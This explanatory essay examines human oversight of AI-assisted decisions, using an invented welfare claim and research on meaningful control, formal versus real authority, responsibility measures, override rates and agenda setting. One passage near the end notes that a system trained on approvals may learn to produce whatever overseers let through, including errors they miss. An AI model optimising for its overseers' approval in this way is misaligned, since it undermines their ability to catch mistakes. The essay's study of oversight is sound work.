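# Human authority over AI-assisted decisions, and how the options and data shown to overseers are constructed

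## What human oversight of an AI-assisted decision is meant to do

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by a person who can influence what the system does or what follows from its output. It has become the usual safeguard where institutions let software prepare decisions about people. A benefits office, a hospital or an employer lets an AI system score a case or propose an action, and requires a staff member to approve the proposal before it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act legally requires such oversight for high-risk uses, including deciding who is entitled to public benefits. How much the approving person controls depends largely on what other people did with the case beforehand.

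### A welfare claim, step by step

In an invented case, a woman loses a part-time job and applies to her municipality for income support. An AI system compares her application with government records, scores how likely she is to fail the eligibility rules, and proposes refusal. A caseworker opens the file and has the final authority to approve the refusal or change it. He does not know that the government records still show the wage from the job she lost.

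Real offices work in much the same way. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. Unlike the invented system, Avola applies the written law as a set of coded rules, which legal experts validated. The city states in its public algorithm register that caseworkers have the final say. One of the study's eight participants, who worked for a municipal ombudsman, pointed out that a check against government databases could fail if the data were out of date. De Troya and colleagues used this point to build a scenario in which a caseworker takes the tool for a neutral application of the law and approves a mistaken refusal. The scenario describes a hazard, not an observed incident, but the caseworker in it need not be unusually careless.

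Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, drew the structure of such decisions as a chain, with a job centre that allocates training as their example:

$$S_t \rightarrow X_t \rightarrow P_t \rightarrow \tilde{T}_t \rightarrow T_t \rightarrow S_{t+1}$$

$S_t$ is everything true of a person at a given time, and $X_t$ is the part of it that the office has recorded. The algorithm uses these recorded features to make a prediction $P_t$, then turns the prediction into a recommended treatment $\tilde{T}_t$. An official then chooses the treatment $T_t$ that the person gets, which helps to determine her situation afterwards, $S_{t+1}$. The hidden remainder, $H_t$, is whatever the recorded features leave out. The official may draw on it deliberately, by reading the claimant's letter, or unconsciously, through prejudice.

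For the welfare claim it helps to add the steps at either end and the screen in the middle.

| Step | In the welfare claim | Who settles it | What the caseworker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the question | "Is her income above the limit?", not "Does she need help this month?" | Legislators and managers | Nothing in this file |
| Gathering data | A wage record from before she lost the job | Record-keeping agencies and the data team | He can ask for newer papers, if the procedure lets him |
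| Scoring | A high probability of ineligibility | The developers | He can disregard the score |
| Turning the score into options | Refuse, approve or postpone; no provisional payment | Managers, who also set the cut-off | Little, unless he may propose something else |
| Presenting | "Refuse" at the top, with "income above limit" as the reason | The interface designers | He can open the documents behind the screen |
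| Responding | Approval, change or a request for information | The caseworker | The decision itself |
| Recording | The outcome and a stated reason | The caseworker, in fields the office designed | What he writes |

The caseworker arrives after five of the seven steps are over, but he can still change the outcome. Tschiatschek and colleagues warn that if officials may depart from recommendations as they please, the managers who picked the algorithm for its social effects no longer control those effects. They also prove that, even where officials may change only a small fixed share of recommendations, a manager who ignores the officials' behaviour can pick the wrong algorithm by the manager's own standards. The caseworker works with material that others prepared, however, so although he can rescue this claimant by asking for a payslip, he cannot grant a provisional payment that nobody provided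 for.

People can also oversee more than individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic and compliance oversight. In systemic oversight, staff watch many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. For example, a caseworker can correct one wrong refusal, while an analyst who notices a run of wrong refusals after job losses can get the data link repaired for everyone.

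### The basic terms

The *overseer* is the person who must review an AI system's recommendation or action and may change it. A *recommendation* is anything the system proposes, such as a score, label, ranking, draft or action. The *option set* is the set of alternatives the overseer sees, including what happens if they are all refused. In the example, that might mean the claim lapses or waits another month. An *override* is a final decision by the overseer that differs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that overseers change. *Rubber-stamping* is approving recommendations without a check that could have led to refusal. A low override rate does not establish rubber-stamping, since a careful overseer of an accurate system will also change very little.

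The caseworker has *formal authority*, the right to make or reverse the decision, but may have much less *real authority*, which is effective control over what the office decides.

A human *in the loop* approves each decision. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate results. In its comparison, approving each case gives the strongest control but is slow, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when cases come fast. Monitoring is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. A person over the loop can cover a very large system but learns late of harm to individuals. Institutions can combine these roles according to the stakes. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, does this by letting the system build a queue for human review but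 not reject anyone on its own. This rule puts a person in the loop for every refusal, but it gives less protection to someone the system ranks so low that nobody reaches her file in time.

According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the phrase "human in the loop" merges usages from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning human responses help to train the model. An office could therefore claim to have a human in the loop because caseworkers' clicks improve next year's model, even if none of them can stop a refusal.

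### What people want from it

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, distinguishes the roles a human might play in an automated decision. Several are relevant to the welfare claim, and they require quite different things of the caseworker.

The most familiar purpose of oversight is catching errors, such as an out-of-date wage. To do that, the caseworker needs a source of facts other than the recommendation. Preventing unfairness takes more than one file, because a caseworker can seldom tell from a single refusal that the system refuses one group more often than another. Gaube and colleagues accordingly list monitoring fairness between groups among the tasks that need aggregate data.

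Unusual cases are different because the system may have made no mistake. Suppose the claimant's income really is above the limit, but she spends most of it on a dying relative whom the rules do not count as family. If the caseworker overrides the system, he is using discretion, which somebody must first have given him.

To respect the claimant, a person should hear her and give her reasons she can dispute, though the outcome may not need to change. If the refusal turns out to be wrong, someone should have to answer for it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes being answerable (in a position to explain or justify a decision) from being accountable (a fit target for blame or praise). A caseworker who can only report that the system proposed refusal is poorly placed to explain or justify the decision, or to be blamed or praised for it.

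An instruction to "check the AI" does not specify which of these jobs the overseer should do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. They told the participants that university rules required a human to confirm the marks and find errors. Many went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or worked on fairness in borderline grades. Afterwards the participants asked, among other things, for a clear account of their role and tasks. The study consisted of four small workshops, so it cannot show how common each approach is. However, the institution could have removed the participants' uncertainty about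 their role in advance.

No overseer can prevent some kinds of harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that when nobody should have deployed a system, even correcting every faulty output leaves it in place and may make it harder to oppose.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that overseers are effective at this if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

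*Causal power* is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The caseworker has it if his override stops the refusal. If a supervisor reinstates the system's proposal by default, the caseworker has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. They distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive options. A caseworker who must write a long report after every override still has causal power, though he may use it less.

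*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and how one can intervene and with what effect. The caseworker doesn't need to understand the mathematics of the score, but he has to know that wage records lag and that a payslip would settle the matter. Broader tasks require more knowledge. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts that people can oversee narrow tools but argues that general-purpose AI automates the analysis itself, so that a reviewer can find a mistake only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out independently. On that argument, a caseworker who receives an AI-written assessment of the whole claim would have to read the whole claim himself, which would use up the time the tool was supposed to save.

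*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts. *Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, which means wanting to reduce risks and giving other people's interests their proper weight. A caseworker whose manager judges him by the number of files he closes has a reason to ignore the payslip. One who dislikes the claimant's ethnic group could do harm by overriding the system to refuse a claim it would have paid.

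On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) fits this account. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how participants saw their own part in the crash, not how responsible they were.

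Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" open, because effectiveness comes in degrees and contexts differ, but they do not say how much is enough. The EU data protection supervisor's checklist on human intervention (EDPS (2026)) likewise ties the strictness of oversight to the level of risk without setting a threshold. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding where oversight failed than for certifying that it succeeded. If the caseworker approved the refusal, one can ask whether he could have stopped it, could have known that he should, was paying attention, and wanted to stop it.

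### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the debate on autonomous weapons and ask when people and machines, taken together, remain under human control in a sense that supports moral responsibility. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. That person may influence part of the process but not the part that matters more morally, or may lack the information and options to do more than press a button when a light goes on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

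*Tracking* requires the decision-making system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is whether the system would have responded differently, and in the right way, if the relevant facts had been different. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It relied on the snow, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow.

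By this test, the recommendation on the woman's claim does not track the loss of her job. The software would recommend refusal whether or not she still had the job, because her old wage is in the record either way. But the system being tested includes staff and procedures as well as software, so a caseworker who routinely asks for a recent payslip can restore the connection between her job loss and the recommendation.

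There is also a choice about whose reasons count, which may be those of the legislators who wrote the benefit rules rather than the caseworker's own. Tracking reasons does not make a system good, since a municipality that wanted to refuse as many claims as possible could have meaningful control over software that did exactly this. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates reasons close to an action, such as the intention to finish this file today, from more distant ones, such as the aim of supporting people who have lost their income. A system may track the first kind but not the second. Sometimes the reasons, properly weighed, do not favour one decision over another, as might be true for the claimant with the dying relative. Kozlovski argues that this framework has paid little attention to such cases and that they raise problems for both of its conditions.

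*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects, and understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can easily happen in the welfare office. The developers know that wage records run months behind but assume that caseworkers check them, while the caseworker knows that he answers for the refusal but assumes that the records are current. The condition fails because no one person meets both requirements, even though every role is filled.

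Under their remedy, users have a duty to check, before they open the first file, whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard. For example, the caseworker should ask how old the wage data are, and the supplier should show the date on the screen.

Neither condition is an agreed standard. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the literature on health care, found tracing in 17 records and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Applying these two conditions can also lead to a different conclusion than applying the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. A caseworker who obtains the payslip and pays the claim has overseen that file effectively, but the office still fails to track job losses in the files his colleagues approve without reading. Tracing requires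 only one suitable person in the chain. If that person is a manager who never sees a claim, the office can meet the condition even though the caseworker who signs the refusal understands very little of what he is approving.

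## Formal authority, real authority and how to measure the difference

The caseworker in the welfare example signs every refusal, so formally he decides every claim. How many he decides in practice depends on how often he knows enough to disagree with the system. Economists have studied the same problem in firms. The sociologist Max Weber had noted that officials can have substantial control over a bureaucracy in which they own nothing. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this control by who holds the information. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives in turn often approve whatever projects the divisions propose.

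### Why an uninformed superior approves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior hires a subordinate to find a project. At least three candidates look alike beforehand, and at least one of them would do her serious harm. Choosing none yields a payoff of zero. If she makes an effort, she has a probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate searches separately and becomes informed with probability $e$. He then makes a proposal if he has one, and she decides.

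If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, worth $B$, whatever he has proposed. If only he is informed, he proposes the project that is best for him, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice suits her. In the simplest version, $\alpha$ is the probability that they prefer the same project, and his choice is worth nothing to her when they differ. She approves his proposal because refusing would bring her zero and, if she chose blindly, she might pick a harmful project. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, although she may have tried to check and failed.

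Before the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not, which happens in a share $(1-E)e$ of cases. The figures below use $B=100$ and $e=0.95$.

| Chance that the superior is informed | Share she decides | Share the subordinate decides | Her payoff if α = 0.9 | Her payoff if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
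| E = 0.8 | 80% | 19% | 97.1 | 85.7 |
| E = 0.1 | 10% | 85.5% | 86.95 | 35.65 |

In the few remaining cases, neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens. Her formal authority is the same in both rows. When she stops informing herself, she loses the same amount of control whatever $\alpha$ is, but this leaves her about 10 points worse off if the subordinate mostly wants what she wants and about 50 points worse off if he doesn't.

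The superior also chooses how hard to look. Aghion and Tirole write $g_P(E)$ for the cost of becoming informed with probability $E$, and she raises her effort until

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(E)$$

The left side is her gain from being informed, which gets her $B$ instead of the $e\alpha B$ she can expect from relying on him. The right side is the cost of a little more effort. A better subordinate makes the left side smaller, so she checks less. Suppose the cost of effort is $50E^2$ and $B$ is 100. Then $E = 1-\alpha e$. With $\alpha=0.9$ and a subordinate who finds an answer half the time ($e=0.5$), she chooses $E=0.55$. If he improves to $e=0.95$, she chooses $E=0.145$. His share of the decisions rises from 22.5% to 81%, so she loses most of her control, but her payoff after the cost of effort rises from about 60 to about 87.

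An overseer who checks less as an AI system improves may therefore be acting sensibly. But this depends on $\alpha$, which the superior in the model knows. An overseer who has stopped checking has no good way to notice if the recommendations start to suit her less well.

### How superiors lose control

Much of the paper concerns circumstances that shift real authority to subordinates while the superior keeps the right to decide. The simplest is overload. If she supervises $m$ subordinates, the cost of attending to one more proposal depends on the total attention she is already giving. Under the cost assumed above, her chance of being informed about each proposal becomes $(1-\alpha e)/m$. A superior who would look into 14.5% of proposals from one good subordinate looks into 2.9% of each subordinate's proposals when she has five.

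To show the effect of urgency, Aghion and Tirole imagine a product that will soon be obsolete, so each day spent checking it loses a day of sales. The superior sets a date on which she will approve even if she has found out nothing, and she sets it earlier when the product's life is shorter. If $\alpha$ is high enough, she approves at once. Aghion and Tirole also mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only after the documents arrive.

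Adding a superior, such as a second official who must sign a welfare refusal, does not necessarily add scrutiny. Superiors who share the gain from a good decision each have less reason to investigate, and each can hope that another will. Whether this outweighs the benefit of having more people check depends on how quickly additional investigation becomes more burdensome for each of them. If the superiors want different things, it may be more likely that one of them will veto a proposal, but the subordinate may also be able to play them off against each other.

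Performance pay gives a subordinate more real authority, because sharing in the profit leads him to find good projects more often and gives his superior less reason to monitor him. When their aims are far apart, he also does better by withholding information that would make her investigation easier. A superior may also want a reputation for intervening only in important matters, so that her subordinates have more reason to look for projects. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows of an option she would prefer and deliberately passes it up.

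### Where the comparison with AI fails

The superior in this model always knows whether she is informed, because she has learned either every payoff or nothing. The caseworker with the out-of-date wage record only thinks he knows the claimant's income. The model explains why someone who knows he is ignorant would approve a recommendation. It leaves out mistaken confidence, which can lead an overseer to approve a bad recommendation after a real check or to override a good one.

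Inaction is also harmless in the model. In a welfare office, though, if the caseworker does nothing, the claim may lapse and the claimant goes without. Whoever decides what happens after a refusal has some agenda control, which is influence gained by choosing which options are put forward. The argument for blind approval also changes if the subordinate's preferred project might be worse for the superior than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who approves only after the subordinate has disclosed verifiable information that rules out the loss-making project. This approach is useful for overseers, because a caseworker who cannot judge an eligibility score can still decline to sign any refusal that arrives without a recent payslip.

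A human subordinate benefits personally from some projects, whereas an AI need not have interests of its own. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which also starts from Weber, argues that an AI agent pursues whatever objective people configure it with and has no independent interest in consolidating authority. On this argument, the gap between formal authority and actual control moves to the people who design and configure the agent. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it suggests how to interpret $\alpha$ for the welfare office. If managers tune the system to cut spending, $\alpha$ is low for a caseworker who wants eligible people to be paid, even though the software gains nothing from a refusal. A system can also serve the right objective badly, so a low $\alpha$ may reflect error rather than a conflict of aims.

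One conclusion of Aghion and Tirole's model depends on human motivation and does not carry over to AI systems. They show that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded, because subordinates who expect to be overruled make less effort, and a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. Overloading a caseworker does not make a scoring system search harder, so the only remaining reason to do it is to save money on staff.

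### The overseer's share of the outcome

One measure of an overseer's control is causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to what happens. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives someone. They point out that an operator may have the authority to override every decision and still have little effect on the distribution of outcomes. They apply their model to weapons that detect and engage targets with some human involvement, and conclude that the human's share of causal responsibility is often low even when the human performs major functions.

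Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An outcome that is always the same has an entropy of zero, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Let $Z$ be the action finally taken, and let $Y$ stand for everything the automation measured, inferred and selected. In the general form that Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give for repeated decisions, the human share is

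$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did, divided by the uncertainty for someone who knows nothing about the case. If no uncertainty remains, the automation alone determined the outcome and the share is 0. If knowing what the automation did does not help predict the outcome, the share is 1.

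In a simplified example, a system recommends refusal in half of all cases and payment in the other half, and an overseer reverses 5% of each at random. Final decisions are still evenly split, so $H(Z)$ is one bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-(0.05\log_2 0.05 + 0.95\log_2 0.95)\approx 0.29$$

The overseer's share is about 0.29, much higher than the 5% of decisions she changed, because rare, unpredictable reversals add a good deal of uncertainty.

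These reversals were random, which shows that the measure captures influence, not quality. An overseer who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. An overseer who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the recommendation predicts the result. An overseer who works through each file independently and always reaches the system's answer also scores 0, because the measure counts only what the human uniquely contributes. The measure also requires a stable process, because the probabilities change if the overseer is still learning or getting tired, and the average may then mislead.

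Entropy cannot be calculated from one event, so the 2023 paper adds two measures for a single past decision. One asks what a rational person in the overseer's place should have believed on all the available information, and whether this is closer to what the system's information alone would have implied or to what the person's own observations would have implied. If the caseworker had nothing but the system's wage record, his share is zero. The other concerns the action he chose, and it compares the expected value of that action with the expected value of the best one:

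$$\mathrm{Rsnble}(x)=e^{\,U(x)-U(x^*)}$$

Here $x$ is the chosen action, $x^*$ is the best one and $U$ is an action's expected value given what he knew. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. An investigator who counted the same loss as ten units would get almost zero, so two people can get different scores only because they measure harm on different scales.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the repeated-decision measure in the laboratory. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors in a simulated factory. The items were rectangles of varying length, and the students had to reject defective ones, which were longer on average but overlapped in length with intact ones. A red or green light showed how a classification system had judged each item. Each student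 worked through 100 items with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, and only the second half of each set counted. The students earned a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. After every item they learned whether they had been right.

The accurate system was right 87% of the time and the less accurate one 69%. The experimenters varied the overlap between the rectangles in the same way, giving some students good information of their own and others poor information. The model predicts the human share for someone who combines both sources perfectly.

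| Student's own information | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the pattern well, with one large exception. Students with poor information should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but they kept almost half of the influence. Together with the system, they were worse at telling defective items from intact ones than the system alone, and they would have done better by always following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating themselves despite immediate feedback.

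A second experiment, with 30 students who had poor information, produced the same gap. Their predicted share of the decision was 12%, but their measured share was 43%. The students also worked with an equally capable system that its designers had made extremely cautious. It missed almost no defects but flagged 65% of the intact items. With this system, the students' predicted share rose to 73% and their measured share to 85%. So a capable system may leave people a large share of the decision if its designers and users disagree about which mistakes are worse.

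In both experiments, the students' ratings of their contribution followed the measured shares fairly closely. But their opinion of the system accounted for more of those ratings than their actual contribution did. So an office that asks its caseworkers how much they decide may mainly learn what they think of the software. The samples were small, the task was artificial, and the students had an independent view of every item, which caseworkers often lack.

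### Why the override rate misleads

Offices more often count overrides, which any case-management system can log. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why the count is hard to interpret. The superior overrules a proposal when she is informed and wants something else, so in the simplest version she overrules a share $E(1-\alpha)$ of the proposals she receives. If she is informed 80% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.9, she overrules 8%. If she is informed only 10% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.3, she overrules 7%. The rates are similar, but in the earlier table her payoff was 97.1 in the first case and 35.65 in the second.

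Overseers with identical reversal rates can differ just as much in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases, and two overseers, Anna and Ben, each review all 1,000 and reverse 50.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| AI errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 10 | 45 |
| Final decisions that are right | 93% | 86% |
| Share of AI errors caught | 40% | 5% |
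| Share of correct recommendations reversed | 1.1% | 5% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 10% |

Without an overseer, 90% of the decisions would have been right, so Anna improved them and Ben made them worse. Ben's results are what we would expect if he had picked 50 files at random. Douer and Meyer's measure does not distinguish the two overseers either. If the recommendations are evenly split between two kinds and each overseer reverses equal numbers of each, both overseers score 0.29.

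Two rates do separate them. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and $f$ the share of its correct recommendations that the overseer reverses. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = p(1-f) + (1-p)c$$

Overriding raises accuracy only if $c/f$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, an overseer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse an error as to reverse a correct answer. Anna is 36 times as likely, and Ben is equally likely to reverse either. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99. These thresholds assume that all mistakes are equally bad. For Ben to break even with the 90% AI, an error he corrects would have to matter nine times as much as one he introduces.

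People who can tell good advice from bad to some extent may still reduce accuracy by overriding it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, using advice from the language model GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that the advice was right in exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, with 9.7% being overrides of wrong advice and 20.8% overrides of correct advice. They thus reversed about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. This was better than chance, but to improve on the AI's accuracy they needed to reverse wrong advice at more than 3 times the rate of correct advice, and they did so at about 1.4 times the rate. Their final decisions were right about 64% of the time, 11 points below the AI alone.

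The same experiment also shows that a lower override rate and higher accuracy do not necessarily mean that people are better at spotting the AI's errors. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical specifications, with an explanation for each. Participants who saw the fuller display overrode the AI less often (25.9% against 35.1%) and were more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%). They followed more of its correct advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of its wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Their accuracy was higher mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was right three times out of four. Across the four versions of the display, Mishra and colleagues could not establish statistically that participants caught fewer errors, but they found no sign that anyone caught more.

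### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use the term *appropriate reliance* for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported an agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and eight reported a switch fraction, the share in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Neither fraction measures whether the agreement or the change was correct. When the answer is a quantity, researchers may use the *weight of advice*, which measures how far people move towards the AI's answer (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A caseworker who estimates an income at €800, sees the system's €1,200 and settles on €1,100 has moved three-quarters of the way.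 This doesn't show whether the move was correct either, since the true income might be €800.

The simplest measures that take correctness into account are *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice. Anna's rates are 60% and 1.1%, and Ben's are 95% and 5%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), however, looks only at cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts over-reliance when the user switches to a wrong answer. A caseworker who makes the same mistake as the system before seeing its advice, and then accepts that advice, has over-relied on it under the simpler definition but not under this one. Percentages from different experiments may therefore not be comparable even if they have the same label.

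Recording a person's first answer also allows two more specific measures, which about half of the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their first answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases in which the two agreed from the start, since those cases do not show whether the advice had any effect.

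Ben's override rate, accuracy and over-reliance would be the same in two very different situations. He let 95 of the AI's 100 errors through. He may have judged 50 of those 100 cases correctly on his own and given way in 45 of them, which is a relative self-reliance of 10%. Or he may have judged only 6 correctly and held firm in 5, which is 83%. In the first situation he knows the work but defers to the AI. In the second he rarely knew the answer, and encouraging him to trust his own judgement would do harm.

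These measures require someone to decide every case before seeing the advice, which takes time and may change how people use the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments had people answer first, and twenty used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their jobs. The measures are therefore better established for laboratory use than for describing professional reviewers.

Measuring over- or under-reliance also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In the used-car experiment, three independent experts determined the right answer for every listing. A welfare office mostly learns of errors through appeals, so it misses wrongful refusals that nobody appeals and mistakes in claimants' favour. It could ask a second team to decide a random sample of files afresh, without seeing the recommendation, and include files in which the caseworker had simply approved it. The sample would have to be fairly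 large. If the system errs in 10% of cases, 200 of Anna's files contain about 20 errors, and an estimate that she catches 40% of them has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. A sample of that size would probably be enough to distinguish her from Ben, but not from a colleague who catches half. Operators that report override rates for deployed systems seldom include a check of this kind.

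### Reviewers who never refuse

An override rate of zero can mean that the overseer has no power, perhaps because she does not open the files or because someone reinstates the recommendation whenever she rejects it. It can also mean that she has a great deal of power, and that the people who prepare proposals expect her to refuse bad ones and so send her only those she would accept. Aghion and Tirole note that anyone who counts overrulings as evidence of real authority must correct for self-censorship, because a subordinate does not propose his favourite project if he knows it will not go through.

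Suppose the welfare office's system at first proposes refusing claims on the basis of old wage records, and for a month the caseworkers reject all of these proposals. The supplier then changes the software so that it proposes refusal only when the wage record is recent, and the overrides stop. Douer and Meyer's measure now gives the caseworkers a share of zero, because the recommendation predicts every outcome. The measure gives them no credit for the errors they would have caught, because those errors no longer occur. Yet their readiness to override the system has affected every later claim of this kind.

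A human subordinate can anticipate a refusal, but a program that scores one file at a time does not. Its recommendations will reflect likely refusals only if people adjust the program or train it on past overrides. If caseworkers' rejections go into a log that neither the supplier nor the managers read, the next month's recommendations will be just as bad. However, a system trained on approvals may learn to produce whatever overseers let through, including errors they do not notice.

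Managers can do damage by confusing the two kinds of rubber stamp. One who assumes that a reviewer with no overrides is powerless may demand a minimum override rate, say 5%, as proof of independence. A reviewer who has found no errors can only meet that quota by reversing decisions more or less arbitrarily, and with a system that is right 90% of the time she would get Ben's results. A manager who wrongly assumes that a reviewer with no overrides is checking the files keeps paying someone who has stopped reading them.

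To tell them apart, the office can add a few test files with known errors to the queue and see whether the reviewer refuses them. It can also check whether the recommendations changed after the approval step was introduced, or after a run of refusals. The threat of refusal depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice that something is wrong. A supplier who knows that she properly checks only one file in ten can expect nine out of ten bad recommendations to go through.

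## How the options put to the overseer are chosen and worded

An overseer's threat to refuse a proposal is weak if refusing would lead to something worse, so the overseer may approve the proposal even after finding every fault in it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much power this gives the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind American towns where a committee or bureau puts a budget to a referendum and residents can only accept or reject it. They called the body that writes the proposal the *agenda setter*, and what follows a rejection the status quo or fallback.

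### Why the fallback matters

Suppose the caseworker wants to pay a claimant at once. The system proposes to hold the payment for 8 weeks while it checks her wages. If he refuses, the file goes back into the general queue for 10 weeks. He accepts because 8 weeks is better than 10. If he could amend the proposal, he would change the 8 weeks to 0.

Now suppose the office changes one rule, so that a colleague decides every refused proposal within 3 weeks. The caseworker will turn down 8, and the longest hold that anyone can get past him is 3. In general, an overseer whose ideal is 0 accepts a proposal $x$ when

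$$|x| \le |q|$$

where $q$ is the outcome of refusing. A designer who wants a hold of $s$ weeks therefore gets $s$ or $q$, whichever is smaller, and gets nothing if the overseer can freely amend.

The caseworker in this example has all the information he needs. Aghion and Tirole's superior loses control because she is uninformed. Romer and Rosenthal's voters, however, are fully informed and vote in their own interest, yet still end up with budgets larger than most of them want. A better explanation of the system's reasoning would not help an overseer in the voters' position.

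Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, although on ordinary cost-benefit grounds the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also show that voters can be better off if the department may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them with no service. The welfare office could similarly pay every claimant a provisional sum during a dispute. This rule would take one decision away from the caseworker, but it would make refusing the system's proposal much less harmful.

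The model assumes that there is one vote, that nobody is uncertain about anything, and that the setter knows what each voter will accept. Rosenthal himself later called its structure "enormous, restrictive" in *The Setter Model* (2012). Designers of a benefits system seldom know each caseworker's limits, though they could learn a good deal from a log of past approvals. In another respect, the model understates the power of those who run such a system. Romer and Rosenthal's setter has to take the fallback from the law, whereas the managers of an office may choose both the proposal and what happens to refused files.

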